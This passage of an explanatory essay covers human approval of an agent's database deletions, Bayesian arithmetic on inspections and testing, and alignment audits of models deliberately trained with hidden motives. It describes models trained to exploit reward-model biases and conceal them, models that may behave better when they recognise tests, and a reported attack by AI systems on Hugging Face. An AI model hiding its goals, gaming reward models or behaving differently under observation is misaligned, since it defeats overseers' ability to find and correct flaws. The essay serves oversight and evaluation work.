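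The approver should also form a view before seeing the agent's. The screen could first show the database's name, its contents and two years of access records from the server, and ask whether anyone still needs the database. It would show the agent's conclusion only after the approver had answered. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. Combining judgements did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, which is another reason to choose an approver who knows the data. This procedure takes longer than clicking a button, so a company should reserve it for the few actions it cannot undo.

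The agent's explanation should be short and consist of claims the approver can check, such as "No program has opened this database since 3 September" and "No backup exists". Each claim could link to the server's own record. A simple program could also flag anything unusual, such as a burst of activity in the same week each year, much as the researchers' note pointed out the odd apartments.

The company can test the approval step by mixing in requests to delete databases it needs, with the delete command disabled. It should count how many of these the approvers reject and how many proper requests they accept, because someone who rejects everything would pass a test made up only of bad requests. Telling approvers their results may also help them improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI has paid too little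 attention to how they learn.

Even a well-designed approval step will let some errors through. If the agent makes 1,000 proposals a year, ten of them are wrong, and approvers catch 47.5% of those, as in the best LSAT group, the company will lose about five databases it needs. If the company moves databases to separate storage for thirteen months instead of erasing them, it can probably recover those five.

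## How much confidence does a clean inspection add?

Before a company gives an agent administrator access, engineers can inspect the agent for a serious flaw, such as a tendency to delete data without checking who needs it. If they find nothing, the company has some reason for confidence. How much depends on how likely the flaw was before the inspection and how often this kind of inspection misses one.

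### One clean inspection, or two

Suppose that 5% of agents like this one have the flaw. Suppose also that the inspection has a detection rate of 80%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 80% of flawed agents, and that it wrongly raises one for 10% of sound agents. All three figures are assumptions. For 1,000 agents, they give these results:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
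| Sound agents | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All agents | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 865 agents with a clean result are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 1.2%. An alarm raises it to about 30% (40 of 135). Most alarms are false because sound agents are far more common than flawed ones, so an alarm justifies a closer look but not yet scrapping the agent.

In general, if p is the chance of a flaw beforehand, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

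p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the detection rate on the company's real agent is only 30%, the inspection misses 35 of the 50 flawed agents, and an agent that passes still has a 3.9% chance of being flawed (35 of 890). A clean result then adds very little confidence, although the inspectors might write the same report as they would with a detection rate of 80%.

The chance of a flaw after a clean result also depends on the starting estimate. A customer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is flawed should still see an 18% chance after a clean result at the original rates. Two people with different starting estimates can therefore accept everything in the same report and reasonably disagree about whether to use the agent.

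If a second inspection has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, it catches eight of the ten flawed agents that got through, and a second clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 1.2% to about 0.26%. If the second inspection misses the same flaws and gives every agent the same result as before, the chance stays at 1.2%. Two teams that apply the same autoencoder to the same layer are probably closer to the second case. The company would do better to have one team read activations and the other search the training data.

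### What testing alone can establish

Engineers can also test the agent without looking inside it. If it fails with probability q on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

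After 1,000 trials without a failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. An agent that proposes 10,000 deletions a year could still get about 30 wrong. The engineers would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

The bound holds only while conditions stay the same. A thousand trials that use variations on ten databases may give the engineers little more evidence than ten trials would. The bound also does not apply if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or if the company later connects the agent to a kind of database that the trials left out.

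Whether testing or inspection is more useful depends on how often the flaw causes misbehavior. If a flawed agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, 300 trials have about a 95% chance of exposing it. A perfect record in those trials lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 0.26%, as much as two independent inspections do. If the agent misbehaves in only one run in 100,000, the same 300 trials will almost certainly miss the flaw, and the chance of a flaw stays at about 5%. An inspection could find such a flaw without waiting for the agent to misbehave, if it reliably detects flaws of that kind.

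### Audits of models with planted flaws

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the flaws inspectors have found in real models, because the number they missed is unknown. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and test whether auditors can identify it.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which human teams investigated a model with a hidden motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found it. That suggests a detection rate of 75%, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

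Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers gave the model this motive. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about these biases and is exploiting them; noticing chocolate in every recipe is not enough.

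Human teams are hard to assemble and cannot play again once they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Five independent runs would include at least one success about half the time, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling lost some of their correct answers.

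Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with agents that could use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in ordinary text. According to Anthropic, these agents found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without NLAs, even with other interpretability tools. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 13% because a different model played the auditor. The NLAs helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a single motive, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

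Knowing where to look helped the agents a lot. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the documents about the Oxford study, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with the full data assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Agents with only the first stage did so well by searching that NLAs gave them no further benefit.

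### Fifty-six flawed models

One hidden motive in one model is a narrow basis for a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers trained all 56 models not to confess.

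The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses another language model to write many opening passages, which the model under audit continues as plain text. Outside the chat format, the model may reveal things it learned to hide as an assistant.

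Tools that read or change activations did less well. They helped somewhat on the easiest models and made the auditor slightly worse, on average, on models whose training explicitly penalised confessions. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, although on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation they raised the auditor's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs. With other tools, the auditor found that bias in 14 or 15 runs. Steering models towards honesty made the auditor less successful, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads.

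These results are better evidence of what an AI auditor can do with a tool than of what the tool can reveal. In one case, the autoencoder identified features for programming test cases, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have drawn the right conclusion from the same output.

The study also shows how inspections with different blind spots can complement each other. Some auditors could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that puts models through many test conversations. They identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for auditors that only chatted. But they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. A company would probably find more by running both kinds of audit separately than by running either kind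 twice.

The table puts these rates into the formula above, still assuming a 5% chance of a flaw beforehand and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Where the detection rate comes from | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 80% | 1.2% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 2.4% |
| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 3.6% |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 4.4% |
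| Hidden-motive game, agents with NLAs and no training data | 12–15% | 4.7–4.9% |

The last row shows almost no gain, because an inspection that flags 12% of flawed agents and 10% of sound ones barely distinguishes between them. The 10% is still an assumption. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the auditor knew this, so the study could not measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. The auditors also had to name the flaw, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. A company might reasonably hold back an agent because something seemed wrong, even if it could not name the flaw, and its detection rate would then be higher than the rate in the table.

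### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that emerge from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, whereas a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. The method of planting also made a large difference in their tests. Averaged over all tools, the auditor's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

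On the other hand, researchers trained these models to keep their flaws secret, and many natural flaws are not secret. If someone asks the agent in the deletion case how it recognises an abandoned database, it may answer that it looks for one nobody has opened for ninety days. An auditor could miss this flaw only if they didn't ask, or didn't realise that some databases are used only once a year.

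Audits with planted flaws therefore give different detection rates for different kinds of flaw, and nobody knows which kind best resembles the flaws in future models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every auditing tool on models trained in many different ways, since a tool that works on one kind of model can fail on another.

Inspectors can also estimate detection rates for natural flaws by having two teams inspect the same agent separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10 flaws, which suggests that it detects about 60% of flaws and that there are about 20 in total. But this assumes that the teams' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same flaws, the true detection rate is lower.

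Planted flaws are a better guide for ordinary code, because a planted flaw is much like one that a programmer leaves in by mistake. A company can add a hidden way around the permission check to several test copies, mix them with unaltered copies and ask auditors which ones are safe. This measures both detections and false alarms.

### What inspection can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In the deletion case, the main claim might be that the agent will not permanently destroy records the company needs. The smaller claims need different kinds of evidence:

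| Claim | What inspection contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every command that destroys data goes through the permission check | Most of the evidence, from reading the code and settings in full | Confirmation that the servers run the same code |
| The agent cannot alter the check | A complete list of its access rights | Attempts by security testers to get around it |
| Approvers refuse wrong deletions often enough | Very little | Their record on planted requests |
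| The company can restore a database after a wrong deletion | Very little | Trial restorations |
| The model will not look for other ways to destroy data | Weak evidence, from activations and written reasoning | Tests, monitoring and limits on access |

Partial transparency can support a claim about a component that someone can read completely. It can also show that a flaw exists or, with an experiment on the activations, that a particular signal contributed to a particular decision. It cannot show that a large model has no other route to the same harm, because most of the model remains unread. It also cannot show how often people make mistakes.

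If a safety case needs all five of its claims to be true, moderate doubts about each one add up. Five independent claims that are each 95% likely have only a 77% chance of all being true (0.95⁵). The company can reduce this problem by arranging the safeguards so that if one fails, another still works. For example, the weak evidence about the model's intentions matters less if the company moves databases to separate storage instead of erasing them.

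AI companies already publish risk reports that make arguments of this kind, and outsiders sometimes review them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development because it could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show whether the model could do those jobs, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of the whole staff could disagree with them, by the same calculation as for tests without failures. The employees surveyed may also share the same mistaken impression.

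Setting out an argument this way lets a reviewer accept one part and question another. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

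### Trusting the inspectors

A company's customers cannot read its permission check, and outsiders normally cannot read a closed model's activations, so most people have to rely on someone else's inspection. They need to know what the inspectors could see and what they were free to publish.

Until recently, evaluators often worked under restrictive terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, so readers could take them into account.

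Evaluators also tended to see a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo cites a case from much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Tests of the model alone would not reveal, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

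In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine this information and share their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

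In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

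The right to disclose redactions is valuable because silent redactions would weaken every clean report. Suppose, in the example of 1,000 agents, that a quarter of all alarms never reached the public. About 899 agents would then appear clean, and 20 of them would be flawed. The chance of a flaw after an apparently clean inspection would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%, even though the inspectors had done their work just as well.

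OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their assignments are limited in time and subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

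In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

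These limits affect which claims an assessor can support. Transluce may be able to judge whether OpenAI's tests would detect deception, since that is its task. Reading internal messages and talking to employees the company did not choose would help it judge whether managers ignore the results.

An evaluator's financial ties to the company are another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. A clean report is weaker evidence if the evaluator could lose future work by writing a critical one, though a paid evaluator can still be honest and competent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*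 (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, anyone relying on a clean report has to read the terms of access along with the findings.
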